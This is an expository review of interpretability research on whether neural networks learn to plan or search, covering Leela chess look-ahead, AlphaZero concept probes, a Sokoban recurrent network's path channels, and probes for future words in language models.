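The results so far could be explained without Leela comparing alternatives. Jenner's post points out that a network could examine one promising line and, if that failed, fall back on some safe move. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, and described to Filan an informal trial on a few puzzles with two moves that each start a winning attack. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the team interfered with one of the moves, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects, as one would expect if the network registered that either move was enough. The team never found a way to collect many such puzzles automatically and did not publish the trial.

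Cruz selected 609 puzzles from about four million. In each, Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and assigned a high probability to one continuation of each move. Patching the square of the third move in one line often increased the odds of the first move in the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves.

The experiment suggests that each first move gets support from its own continuation, but it doesn't show that any part of the network compares the two continuations. Leela's move probabilities have to add up to one, so when two moves share most of the probability, anything that lowers one will raise the other. L12H12 seemed to process the two lines independently in these puzzles, although Cruz saw some mixing between lines in a few handmade positions with two checkmates. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing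 Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result using a different method. It breaks a newer Leela network into learned features and finds that the sets of features most responsible for the network's top two moves overlap by only about 7%.

So Leela may develop several candidate moves in parallel and choose between them only at the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. This is something close to search, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, if each move's score rises and falls with the quality of the position at the end of its line, but not if the scores reflect only how familiar each tactic looks.

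### Look-ahead or a pattern several moves long

A comment on the post for *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* offers a rival explanation. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece guards g8, and a rook is ready to swing over to the h-file. The network could use this pattern, which includes the rook's future move, without a general procedure for playing moves out in its activations and judging the result. A network that relied on such patterns would need many versions of each one in its training data, while a general procedure should also work in unusual positions.

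One critic tried to separate the two explanations using Leela's second output, an estimate of the chances of winning, drawing and losing. The critic reasoned that if Leela plays the first move of a checkmate because it has calculated the checkmate, its estimated chance of winning should also be high. The test positions came from composed chess problems, which are designed to be surprising and look unlike ordinary games. After filtering, 1,895 problems with a single winning move remained, and Leela chose that move in just over half of them. In the mating problems it solved, its average estimate of winning was about 40%, compared with about 30% in those it failed. Both figures are far below the certainty that a calculated checkmate would justify. Leela also got the first move right more often in longer mates than in short ones.

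This is fairly good evidence that Leela doesn't usually calculate composed problems through to mate, but weaker evidence against look-ahead in Jenner's sense. A network that represents only the move after its next one doesn't look far enough ahead to reach the end of a mate in eight, so its success needn't decline steadily as problems get longer. It should do better on mates in two, and the critic found no such advantage, but composers may also give short problems more surprising first moves, which could hide this advantage. Jenner replied that the problems are so hard that Leela probably gets many first moves right by luck. Discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve was meant to prevent this.

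The conference version of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* repeats the interventions on the original puzzles and measures the change in Leela's winning estimate instead of the change in its chosen move. Patching the third move's target square also lowered the estimate, as did cutting the link in L12H12. In those positions, both Leela's evaluation and its move depend on information stored at the square where a later move will land.

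These results don't rule out the pattern explanation, because a sufficiently detailed pattern recogniser could also mark the rook's destination and rely on it. Cruz found that one head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five, which suggests that the network reuses some machinery. But Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The critic allowed that Leela might combine patterns with occasional look-ahead, and Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The two disagree more about where pattern recognition ends and an algorithm begins than about Leela itself.

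Testing on unfamiliar positions would help settle how general the mechanism is. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that another network that plays without external search, rated 2750 in standard chess, drops to roughly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The drop suggests dependence on familiar patterns, but it doesn't rule out look-ahead. A network that looked ahead using learned patterns to choose which moves to consider would also play worse, because those patterns would be less reliable.

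### Correct lines that the network discards

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves, since they would not know which line to look for in the others. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) included some that it fails. They used the logit lens, which removes the contributions of all later layers, to read off the move Leela would play after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle or late layer but not in the final output.

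The three look-ahead tests gave similar results when repeated on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, in which Leela represented the winning continuation but played a different move. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and the same single weight in L12H12 still affected the log odds of the correct move. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

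Leela usually played cautiously on the forgotten puzzles. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela chose a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers apply a general preference for safety, so they steered the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same steering raised its success on a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%, although Leela now failed some that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had got right before, so the steering does not specifically repair overruled look-ahead.

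This weakens any argument that Leela's mistakes show an absence of look-ahead. Across the forgotten puzzles as a group, the internal evidence for the correct line is almost as strong as when Leela plays it. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and in about half of those the mate is only two of the solver's moves away, so a critic without the internal evidence could reasonably take the blunder as proof that the network had not looked even that far.

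The study widens the range of tested positions only a little. Sandmann and colleagues kept the original filters for difficult tactics and required that Leela find the rest of the winning line after being given the first move. Quiet positions, which make up much of an ordinary game, remain largely untested. Many of them have no single best continuation, so a probe for the third move would have no correct answer to learn.

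### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Search involves evaluating positions as well as considering future moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned by playing against itself, for a broad range of human chess concepts, including those people use to evaluate positions. They took many of the labels from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety. They trained probes on different layers and at different stages of AlphaZero's training to chart where and when each concept became readable. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the "bishop pair", the advantage of still having both bishops, was clearest in the middle to late layers and very late in training.

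*Searching for Search* warned that a king safety probe might really be reading the number of pieces on the board. If the king safety score had a correlation of 0.8 with the number of pieces across the dataset, a linear probe that could read only the number of pieces would still account for $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the variance in king safety. Its accuracy might even improve from layer to layer if the piece count became easier to read. One remedy is to test the probe on positions that all have the same number of pieces. If it can still distinguish safe kings from exposed ones, it is reading something more than the piece count.

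Even a sound king safety probe would provide little evidence about whether the network searches. It would show that the network represents a fact about the current position, but a search would also have to evaluate positions that haven't arisen. Jenner and colleagues note that this earlier work did not specifically look for look-ahead.

McGrath and colleagues also made what they call a preliminary investigation of AlphaZero's representations at a lower level, and this part did not start from a list of human concepts. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activations as the product of two smaller ones:

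$$Z \approx AF, \qquad A \geq 0,\ F \geq 0$$

Each row of $Z$ holds the activations at one square in one position. Each row of $F$ is a recurring pattern of activity, or factor, and $A$ records how strongly each factor is present at each square. Because nothing in $A$ or $F$ can be negative, the method builds activations only by adding factors, which tends to make the factors easier to interpret. A researcher can colour a chessboard with a factor's values in $A$ to try to work out what the factor responds to. Some of these maps appeared to show threats and the moves open to the opponent.

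The factorisation offered candidates that the researchers had not labelled beforehand. It did not remove the king safety problem, because a map that looks like a threat could also track something that usually accompanies threats, and seeing a factor doesn't show that later layers use it. The method also has its own assumptions about format, since someone has to choose the number of factors and it finds only structure that adds up from non-negative parts.

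*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extended the search for unlabelled concepts in AlphaZero and added a way to check them. The method extracts candidate concepts without human labels, then keeps those that can be taught to another AI agent and are absent from human games. Four top grandmasters studied positions illustrating the concepts, to test whether people could understand and apply them. A concept that passes these checks is at least useful for choosing moves, and nobody would have thought to train a probe for it.

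## Sokoban: one network studied through behaviour, probes, a dictionary and its weights

The experiments on Leela covered only a few later moves, in positions researchers had picked because a single line wins. In the puzzle game Sokoban, two teams have read whole plans from a network's activations, altered them, and seen the network carry out the altered plans. One team also looked for signs that the network compares alternative plans and found none. The same team later used the weights to trace how the network builds a plan, so we can check the null result against the mechanism.

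### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban player walks through a walled grid and pushes boxes until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box that goes into a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. The standard levels in these studies have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area.

The network is a DRC(3,3), or Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, which Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. Every layer keeps two sets of activations, a hidden state and a cell state, with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board.

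A layer updates each square by combining the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small table of weights (a kernel) everywhere on the board. Information therefore travels mostly one square at a time, although the network also passes along a summary of the whole board. Unlike Leela, which works out each move from scratch, the DRC carries its activations from one move to the next, so it can keep building a plan while it plays.

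The network had no built-in simulator of the game or search routine. It learned by trial and error from rewards of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for each move. The two teams trained separate copies, one for 250 million moves and the other for 2 billion, and presented the board in slightly different formats. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI worked with both teams, so their results are not fully independent.

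### Extra time and pacing

Guez's team found that the network solves more levels if it processes the opening position several times before it has to move. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment, six of these thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. That is a net figure, since the network solved an additional 6.9% of all levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without the extra steps. The benefit was slightly smaller with 16 steps.

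The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where putting a box on a target early is a mistake. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it placed its first box about four moves too soon without them. In one example, the network without thinking time nudges box C to the right, then pushes box A onto its target, after which box B can no longer get through. With thinking time, it starts with A, and all the boxes fit.

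The network also gains computing time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward and leaves the puzzle unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles in a large set of medium-difficulty levels. Most began in the first five moves, when a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early cycles. In another test, the team made the network stand still for as long as the cycle would have lasted. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 moves.

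To check whether the DRC paced only because it was poorly trained, the team trained a comparison network without memory on the same levels. This network played worse but almost never paced. Pacing could not have helped it, because without memory it would return to the same square and make the same move forever. Training was therefore long enough to remove seriously harmful cycles, and the fact that the DRC still paced suggests that pacing helps it somewhat.

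In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, Garriga-Alonso told Filan that the thinking-time result had suggested an iterative algorithm, which could use more computation to consider more solutions. But extra time could also help a network that only ever considers one solution. If a plan spreads across the board one square at a time, a long route needs many ticks to form, and a network that has to move immediately will act on an incomplete plan. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations, although both imply that the network contains something like a plan.

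### A plan written on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, because each square's future in Sokoban depends mainly on its neighbours. They trained linear probes for two concepts. One gives the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, and the other gives the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept has five labels: up, down, left, right and never. The correct labels are known only after the level ends, so the probes have to read predictions about the network's own behaviour.

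To make a prediction about a square, the main probes used only the 32 cell-state activations at that square. They did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so most of the information came from the network's processing rather than from the visible position. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input barely improved it, so the network seems to store its prediction for a square at that square.

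When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is occasionally missing or wrong. Bush and colleagues watched these routes form over successive ticks, several at the same time. Some grew forwards from a box, and others grew backwards from a target, through the squares from which a player could push a box onto it. In a few examples, a longer route replaced a direct one that turned out to be blocked, or two boxes swapped targets. When the team held the player still for five moves, the probes predicted what the network would later do more accurately over the 15 ticks.

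To test whether the network acts on these arrows, the team designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state along the short route, and its vector for a direction to the cell state at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

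The edits to the player's route worked in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. The edits to a box's route worked in 56% of levels at the first layer and 81% at the third. Random vectors of similar size worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, with very uneven results, but only 4% of the time for boxes at the third layer. When an edit supplied only the beginning of a new route, the network often filled in the rest.

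Bush and colleagues infer from these results that the network's algorithm strongly resembles parallelised bidirectional search, which extends many partial routes at once from both ends. The evidence that the network holds and uses a plan is strong. Their evidence that it evaluates plans consists of examples in which the arrows changed for the better. They call this part of the work qualitative. A procedure that repairs a single draft plan could produce similar pictures.

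### Box directions and player directions

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own network. The probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4 and the one for the player's directions 72.3. They edited the hidden and cell states to make a probe read a different direction, choosing the smallest edit that would do so:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

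The vector $p$ is the probe's direction, and $\alpha$ is the score the activation has to reach on the probe. If the activation already scores above $\alpha$, it doesn't change. The team used this method because adding a fixed multiple of $p$ made the network move at random.

The network did not follow some edits, such as those that would push a box against a wall and leave it unable to reach a target. The team therefore also reported a best-case score, which counts an edit as successful if the network follows at least one of the three alternative directions. This score was 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for player directions. The 7% figure for player directions is an average over all the alternatives.

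Bush and colleagues could redirect the player almost every time, but their levels gave it a free choice between two paths to the same area. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened during ordinary play, when the player is often pushing a box. The box's route then determines where the player must go, so the player's arrows have little effect. In a custom level with one box and two equally good paths to it, editing the player's arrows on the first move did determine which path the network took. The weak average effect in ordinary play therefore reflected the situations tested as much as the representation.

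Accurate arrows also don't show how a network produced them. The memoryless comparison network represents a long-term plan too, and a probe on all its layers reached an F1 score of 84.5 for box directions. It recomputes this plan at every move without improving it as the level goes on, whereas the DRC refines its plan over time. One has to watch the arrows change to see this difference.

### No value for each plan

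If the DRC searches in the sense that Taufeeque and colleagues use, it should score alternative plans and select the best. Garriga-Alonso told Filan that this looked promising to test because a network that plans this way should contain a number for each option and a mechanism that picks the largest, even if a researcher doesn't understand how it represents possible futures or what makes it favour one. In the same interview, Garriga-Alonso doubted whether planning has to look like this, though the doubt came from conversations about how AI systems might deceive people, not from the Sokoban results.

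The network's critic, an output used only in training, already produces a number that seems suitable. It estimates the total reward the network will collect from the current position onwards. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict this estimate from the activations of the whole board. Depending on the layer, the probe explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance ($R^2$).

This says little about search. The critic computes its estimate from the third layer's hidden state, so the information had to be there in some form. The estimate also concerns the future that the network expects, not the futures it might have chosen instead. For a plan already in place, moreover, the value is mostly a matter of length. Suppose the network will solve a new level in $n$ moves. Ignoring the discount that training applies to later rewards, it will collect

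$$10 + 4 - 0.1n$$

which is 11 points for a 30-move solution and 9 for a 50-move one. Anything that roughly counts the arrows can predict this number without comparing two plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence that the probe was doing just that. They averaged every channel over the board, which removes all information about where a route runs. A probe trained on these averages still explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variance. Such a probe could hardly distinguish between two routes of the same length to different targets.

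The network might instead store a separate score for each plan on the squares that the plan crosses. The researchers trained probes to predict the critic's estimate from single squares, and these explained between 41.0% and 79.2% of the variance. They saw no sign in the readings across the board that different routes had different values. They had also failed to find two plans represented at the same moment, although the arrows for a box sometimes showed one route and later another.

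They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of positions and always expands the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves to go. The number of positions it has to expand is one measure of how hard a level is to search. This number did not correlate with how much thinking time the network needed. If the network were running something like A* with a similar estimate, the two should have risen together.

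Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network lacks explicit search. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" an online search algorithm, mainly because of the network's behaviour. Low confidence was appropriate because a search could use estimates other than A*'s, or numbers unrelated to the critic's.

### A dictionary that led to the channels

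The team also tried an open-ended method on the same network, training sparse autoencoders on the hidden state at individual squares. These autoencoders rebuild activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. The one the team examined most closely worked on the last layer and could use eight features at a time.

It gave them features for each of the four next moves, for target squares, and for targets with and without a box. The researchers then noticed that single channels of the network already carried the same information, and they compared how well each method identified the next move. The figures are F1 scores.

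| Next move | Single channel | Sparse autoencoder feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 91.7 | 84.1 | 91.7 |
| Down | 88.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

The autoencoder features scored 5.9 points below the channels on average, though for target squares the feature scored 98.0 and the channel 97.8. Every feature the team could interpret also appeared in a single channel. The probes, which could combine all the channels, did only slightly better than the best one, so there was little for a dictionary to separate.

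The comparison understates the dictionary's value, because the researchers knew which channels to score only after using it. The discovery also let the team replace the network's final stage, which accepts only boards of the size it trained on, with a simple rule that reads the next move from the activations. The rest of the network could then play on bigger boards. It solved one much larger level after 128 thinking steps, but failed most of the large levels they tried.

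Still, the features they could interpret concerned the next move and objects on the board. They found none for a rejected route or the value of a plan. An open-ended method had helped them find a good place to look, but they hadn't learned from it how the network forms a plan.

### From channels to a planning mechanism

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, inspected all 96 hidden-state channels by hand and then studied the kernels that connect them. They found 20 channels for box movement, 10 for player movement, and 29 that combine several directions, and they call these 59 the path channels. A high value at a square in a "box down" channel means the player will push a box down from there.

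Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. If one box will go right and another will later go down, the short-term channels hold "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". Once the first box has passed, the network moves "down" into the short-term channels.

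To check that these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased the channels' memory. At each move, they replaced the channels' activations with ones the network had computed from the previous position alone, starting from a blank state. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased explains at most part of the gap.

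Editing the channels also controlled the network better than using the probes had. Edits to the box-movement channels redirected the network in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the old probe. For player movement, the success rate was 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with the probe. Most of the plan was therefore where the direction probes had been reading it, but the probes had combined many channels into one reading, which worked less well for the player than for the boxes.

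A plan begins when the first kernels detect the boxes, the player and the targets and mark a few squares near them. Other kernels then lengthen these fragments. If "box down" is active at one square, one kernel activates it at the square below and another activates it at the square above, so the same route can grow from either end. Other kernels link channels for different directions, which lets a route turn. These are weaker than the kernels that extend a route in a straight line, so a route normally runs straight until something stops it.

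Walls and targets stop it by contributing negative values. The hidden state is the product of two terms,

$$h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

where $c$ is the cell state, $o$ is the output gate, and $\odot$ means multiplying them number by number. In most networks of this family, the output gate lies between 0 and 1. In the DRC it runs from −1 to 1, so a wall can turn a positive entry in the plan negative.

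These negative values can also undo parts of a route. The kernels that extend a route spread whatever value is at its end, so a negative value at a wall travels back along the squares that led there. Another set of kernels uses a winner-takes-all mechanism: the short-term channels at each square suppress one another, so the strongest direction grows and the rest fade.

### One plan, built and pruned

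The paper follows these parts through a level on a 20-by-20 board, where a route has to grow backwards from the target towards a box. The route grows upward from the target. The box would travel down it, so the "box down" channel activates at one square after another along the route.

The chain reaches a junction where the route could continue straight up or turn towards the box. Both options become active, the straight route ("box down") strongly and the turn ("box right") weakly, because the straight kernels have larger weights. Winner-takes-all suppresses the weaker option, and the chain continues up until it meets a wall. It then turns along the "box right" channel and runs into a second wall.

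At this second wall the output gate becomes strongly negative, and so does the "box right" activation. The negative value spreads back along the dead end and weakens the "box down" activation at the junction, so the previously suppressed option to turn can grow. A new chain then extends from the junction and meets the chain coming from the box, completing the route.

The researchers tested this account by forcing the activations at the second wall to be positive. This stopped the retreat, and the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was collapsing next to a negative value. It prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure is unsurprising because negative values in the short-term channels also take part in winner-takes-all, but the dead-end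 explanation doesn't cover every revision there.

A simpler level isolates the choice between two equally long routes. A box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are visible in the network's channels on the first move. The network's weights for "down" are slightly stronger, and within about two moves the route that starts with "down" suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

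So the network can represent two routes at once, which the earlier study had been unable to find. The way that study trained its probes may help explain why. Taufeeque and colleagues had left out the first five moves of every level because the plan was still forming then, and in the two-route level the competition was over by the third move. Their labels also recorded only the direction the box eventually took, so training rewarded the probes for identifying the winning route.

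The mechanism may also explain the results about thinking time and A*. A* expands positions one by one, so it takes longer on a level with many promising-looking dead ends. The DRC extends many fragments at once, each by about a square at a time, so its thinking time should depend more on how far the fragments have to extend. That would fit the finding that levels needing more thinking steps have longer solutions, regardless of how many positions A* expands.

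The account also helped the researchers repair a failure. On large boards, the activations fade as a route gets longer, and the plan stops growing before the two ends meet. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve one family of zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, where it had failed on any wider than 15. A factor of 1.4, tried on a 40-by-40 level, trapped the plan in a loop. The researchers also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points, and winner-takes-all connections in most of them. These structures don't seem to be accidents of one training run, though all five networks have the same design and play the same game.

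### Does activation strength amount to a value?

*Interpreting learned search* argues that the strength of a path channel is analogous to a value function, which rates options in a planning algorithm. Strength spreads along a route, obstacles reduce it, and the stronger of two routes survives. No single unit stores the rating, so a researcher looking for a separate score for each plan would not have found one. Each square on a route affects its neighbours, and the paper describes the value of a plan as "the result of an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment".

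But strength differs from an estimate of reward in one important respect. The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. When they set the initial activations so that each route had two squares left to complete, the longer route won because its chain arrived with a higher activation. When they left three squares on the longer route and two on the shorter one, the shorter one won.

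Training penalises every move, so a good estimate of reward would favour the short route in both cases. The network usually finds short routes because its kernels usually connect them first, not because the strengths record the length of the finished plan.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the paper, makes more restrained claims than the 2025 version, whose title included "a transition model and value function". Its abstract describes the kernels as representing "part of a learned transition model", meaning knowledge of how moves change the board. The abstract calls the whole a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" and does not mention a value function. The channels, the extension and the pruning all remain, so the researchers mainly changed how closely they compare the network's method to textbook search.

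The choice of words matters for safety. The 2025 version presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues define as having both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. The DRC produces partial routes, discards some and joins others, which is much of what people mean by search. It is less clear that it represents an objective. Its routes lead to targets because the kernels start chains there, and activation strength seems to reflect how well a route holds up against obstacles and competing routes. That strength could be called a value, but it isn't an explicit objective that an auditor could simply read off.

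### What the value probe missed

In hindsight, the weights show that the value probe targeted the wrong variable as well as the wrong format. The researchers trained it to predict the critic's estimate, which depends heavily on the number of moves left, but the strengths that decide between routes ignore length. Even a flawless probe for the critic's estimate need not have detected those strengths. In the terms of the Bayes calculation, the test had low coverage for the kind of selection this network performs, so its null result was only weak evidence against it.

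The direction probes make a better case for targeted tests. Researchers chose box directions because they understood Sokoban, and the choice was right, since the path channels contain the same variable at the same squares. Taufeeque and colleagues used future box and player moves to label the channels and check the labels. Bush and colleagues had also seen the arrows growing from both ends before anyone found the kernels responsible. The probes could not explain why one arrow replaced another. That depended partly on the strength of the activations the probes were already reading, but only an analysis of the weights showed how the strengths interact.

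That analysis is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and these unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels. The path channels also don't hold everything, since erasing the non-path channels causes a 10.5% loss. Small changes to an obstacle or to the player's position sometimes alter the chosen plan for no reason the researchers can identify.

The largest gap in this account is what determines which box the network moves first and when it switches to another. The mechanism explains only how a route forms for each box. Probes for the next box had an F1 score of 74.2 but only a small effect on behaviour, with a best-case score of 15.1%. In one level, the network fails by repeatedly putting one box on a target, taking it off, and putting another there instead, as though it were planning for each box separately. Yet it usually handles such conflicts,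 and the extra thinking time helps most when placing a box too early would ruin the level. If the network compares whole plans at all, it may well do so when choosing the order of the boxes, which neither the probes nor the analysis of the weights has explained.

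## Probing language models for words they have not yet written

In Sokoban, researchers could draw a network's plan on the board and compare it with the moves that followed. A language model has no board, and nobody knows in advance how it would store a plan to end a line with "night". But researchers can easily collect the text it goes on to write, so most have started by testing whether activations early in a text predict later words.

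### From the next few tokens to the whole response

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for words not yet written in the activations of GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers copied the activation at "in" from a single layer into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would continue that prompt the same way. Using a prompt trained for this purpose, they recovered later tokens from one middle-layer activation with just over 48% accuracy. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, was 20.1% accurate.

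The method supplied the intervening tokens, so the model already had "New" when it had to produce "York". Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% at low confidence to 95% at near certainty. A model about to write a familiar name may well already encode the rest of it, and Pal and colleagues did not call this planning.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did use the word "planning", and for something more ambitious. They trained probes on activations from the prompt to predict properties of the whole response: its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, the option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer would be correct, and whether it would take the right side on a factual claim. If a probe did clearly better than chance, they concluded that the model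 was planning its response.

By that standard, all eight of the main models planned. The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and more weakly in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing in both kinds of model. They were less accurate on prompts from a different dataset, but still beat random guessing. The probes scored better on larger models than on smaller ones in the same family. For the two properties tracked through the response, accuracy started high, dipped in the middle and rose towards the end.

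Models did much worse than the probes when asked directly to estimate the length of their answers. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that models encode more of a plan than they can report. But the probes were trained on measured answer lengths, and the models had no such record of their past answers.

### Predictable text without a plan

A probe can predict later text from something simpler than a plan, as with the model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. The properties in Dong and colleagues' study could be predictable in this way. Hard maths problems take more steps than easy ones, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the number of steps before the model has worked out any of them. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to feature a duck than a squirrel. A classifier trained on the text of the prompts would have been a stronger baseline than random guessing.

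In an appendix to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen repeated the animal experiment. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal, then kept only the stories that used the four most common animals. A probe on the last token of the prompt had an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama-3-8B at every layer but the first, close to the original result. The F1 was close to 0.6 on two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 on the rest.

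They then tested whether the models used what the probe had found. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's last-token activations at every layer into the first prompt's run. If those activations determined the animal, the first story should have had the second story's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model they patched. In most cases the animal didn't change.

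This is good evidence that the last token does not determine the choice by itself. It is weaker evidence that the model hasn't made a choice, because the patch leaves the rest of the first prompt in place, and the model can still attend to the pond and arrive at the duck again. Hanna and Ameisen allow that several features may matter and that a strong effect might require changing all of them. They also note that when one model wrote that "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage, the adjectives would have suited many animals, so the wording gives no sign that the model was preparing for a fox. Dong and colleagues list the causal role of these representations as an open question.

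### Memorised labels and unused information

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control tasks mentioned earlier, using probes that label each word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the gap between the real and random scores:

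| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. Dong and colleagues also used probes with a hidden layer, but the probes' scores stopped improving at 128 units or fewer and partly carried over to new datasets, so memorisation probably explains little of their result.

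A control task has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

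High selectivity still doesn't show that a network uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, roughly as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with. With random starting representations, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial version of the task, the networks only had to compare the first letters of two strings, but a probe could still detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random further along the strings.

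Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result from a probe can be more informative than a positive one. Their point concerns a single named property, so if a good probe can't find tense, the network probably doesn't rely on tense. The same reasoning doesn't extend to planning in general, because a network could plan using properties that nobody has thought to name. Null results are therefore still weak evidence against search, as argued earlier.

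### A rhyme at the line break

Rhyming couplets make a better test than stories about animals, because the last word of the first line limits which words can end the second. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt ends with the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

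Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed most of each second line and let each model complete it. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write, and tested them on the other 200. They were most interested in the newline, the token that ends the first line, where an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had found signs of a planned rhyme. At that point the model has read all of the first line and none of the second.

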